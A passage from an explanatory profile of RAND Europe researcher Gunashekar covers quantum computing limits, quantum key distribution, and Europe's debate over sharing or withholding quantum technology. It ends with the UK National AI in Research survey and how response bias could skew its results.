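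steps, compared with an average of about $N/2$ tries on an ordinary computer. For a trillion delivery plans, that means some 785,000 steps instead of 500 billion. But a plan with 100 yes-or-no decisions has $2^{100}$ versions, and at a million steps a second Grover's algorithm would need about 28 years. Real delivery problems do have patterns, and ordinary software already uses them to find good plans quickly. The hope of solving otherwise intractable problems therefore rests on quantum algorithms that exploit those patterns better.

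According to the article, quantum computers may eventually break RSA, a widely used encryption system, while quantum key distribution could offer "intrinsically secure" communication. In this method, two parties exchange a secret key as quantum signals, and an eavesdropper who measures the signals disturbs them in a way that can be detected. Physics guarantees this security only for ideal equipment. Real detectors have flaws that an attacker can use, and the two parties still need another way to check each other's identity.

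Gunashekar and colleagues write that optimism is growing that commercially viable quantum technology "may become a reality over the next ten years", but acknowledge that fully operational commercial quantum computers are still in development. They therefore argue for early and sustained investment in what they call quantum readiness, which covers education, the workforce, infrastructure and governance.

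Europe's record suggests that early investment in science alone won't be enough. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) credits the EU with more than 21% of the world's quantum publications, ahead of China at 18.7% and the United States at 14.2%. Yet the EU holds only 11.2% of patents and attracts 19.2% of venture capital by deal value, compared with 29% and 55% for the United States. More physicists would mainly strengthen research, which Europe already does well. These figures support the broader mix of skills in the roundtable report, particularly if it includes people who can turn research results into products.

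### Open partnerships or guarded technology

Gunashekar was due to speak in the session that Alpha Events advertised on international collaboration and "quantum nationalism", roughly the tendency of governments to treat the technology as a national asset. The programme lists questions about how collaboration can speed up innovation "while balancing national security interests", and how businesses and governments can reduce the friction that nationalism causes. The wording leans towards openness, but it doesn't show his own position. The skills report gives a somewhat better indication. Its first policy consideration is to join forces with trusted partners, which favours collaboration but leaves room to exclude some countries.

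*From niche innovations to global powerhouse*, published by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), argues for withholding some technology. European firms have an edge in lasers, cabling and refrigerators for quantum machines. The EU could keep such technology from rivals, or share it with allies in exchange for theirs. In *Europe's Quantum Moment*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Muzikárová also wants safeguards for sensitive research, partly because quantum technology could strengthen Europe's military power.

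Dugo and Sisto (2026), in *Europe's quantum edge depends on staying connected*, start from the same strengths but reach a different conclusion. Europe has influence because foreign firms depend on its suppliers. For example, the Californian company Rigetti cools its chips with refrigerators from Bluefors in Finland. Dugo and Sisto argue that trying to rebuild every layer of quantum computing at home would spread the EU's scarce talent and money too thinly and weaken the partnerships that bring in customers and expertise.

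The disagreement depends largely on how quickly a buyer could replace a European supplier. Threatening to withhold a refrigerator gives the supplier influence if building a rival takes ten years, but if it takes two, the threat mostly encourages customers to start building their own, and the supplier loses sales as well as influence. ECFR itself notes that the sector keeps changing as the technology advances rapidly, which makes any such advantage risky to rely on. A government may still reasonably protect military research, even at a commercial loss.

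A middle course is to cooperate closely within a group of allies. In *Entangled Interests in Quantum Technology*, a policy brief for the German Marshall Fund, Gorman and Pugh (2026) recommend that the United States, Japan and Europe align their policies on innovation and economic security. Their proposal resembles the skills report's idea of trusted partners, though it doesn't settle how far the allies should trust one another.

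According to Stanciuc (2026), in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*, the European Commission's Quantum Act proposal of November 2026 would exclude companies under non-EU control from public quantum contracts. Unless the final text makes exceptions, that would affect British and American suppliers as well as Chinese ones. The proposal also leaves research funding to the next EU budget, so the Act itself would not secure the sum in Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) for research.

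### How researchers in the UK use AI

In 2026 Gunashekar also returned to an older interest, how research works. He is named first among the eight people on the RAND Europe team running the UK's first National AI in Research survey, which RAND Europe still listed as under way in early September. The UK Metascience Unit, a public body that studies how to improve research, commissioned and funded the survey, which is one of the actions in the government's AI for Science Strategy.

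The survey is about how researchers use AI, what helps or hinders them, and how policy could support responsible use. It covers several kinds of AI and every stage of research, from forming a hypothesis to publishing the results. To design it, the team reviewed the literature, held a workshop with the Metascience Unit and ran a pilot. RAND Europe describes a research community divided over which uses are acceptable. Supporters hope for progress on problems such as detecting disease, while others worry about unreliable results, bias and the loss of research skills.

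A survey like this has to reach people who don't care for AI. Newcastle University's *UK National AI in Research Survey*, an invitation to its staff, encourages researchers to take part even if they never use AI. If 60% of researchers used AI and users were twice as likely as non-users to reply, users would make up 75% of the replies. The team could correct for an excess of, say, young computer scientists, because universities know roughly how many they employ, but there is no such count of researchers who are enthusiastic about AI.

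The government intends to repeat the survey, which would make this bias less damaging if it stayed the same. If real use rose from 60% to 80% and users remained twice as likely to reply, the survey would correctly show an increase, but it would be from 75% to 89%, which is smaller than the real rise.
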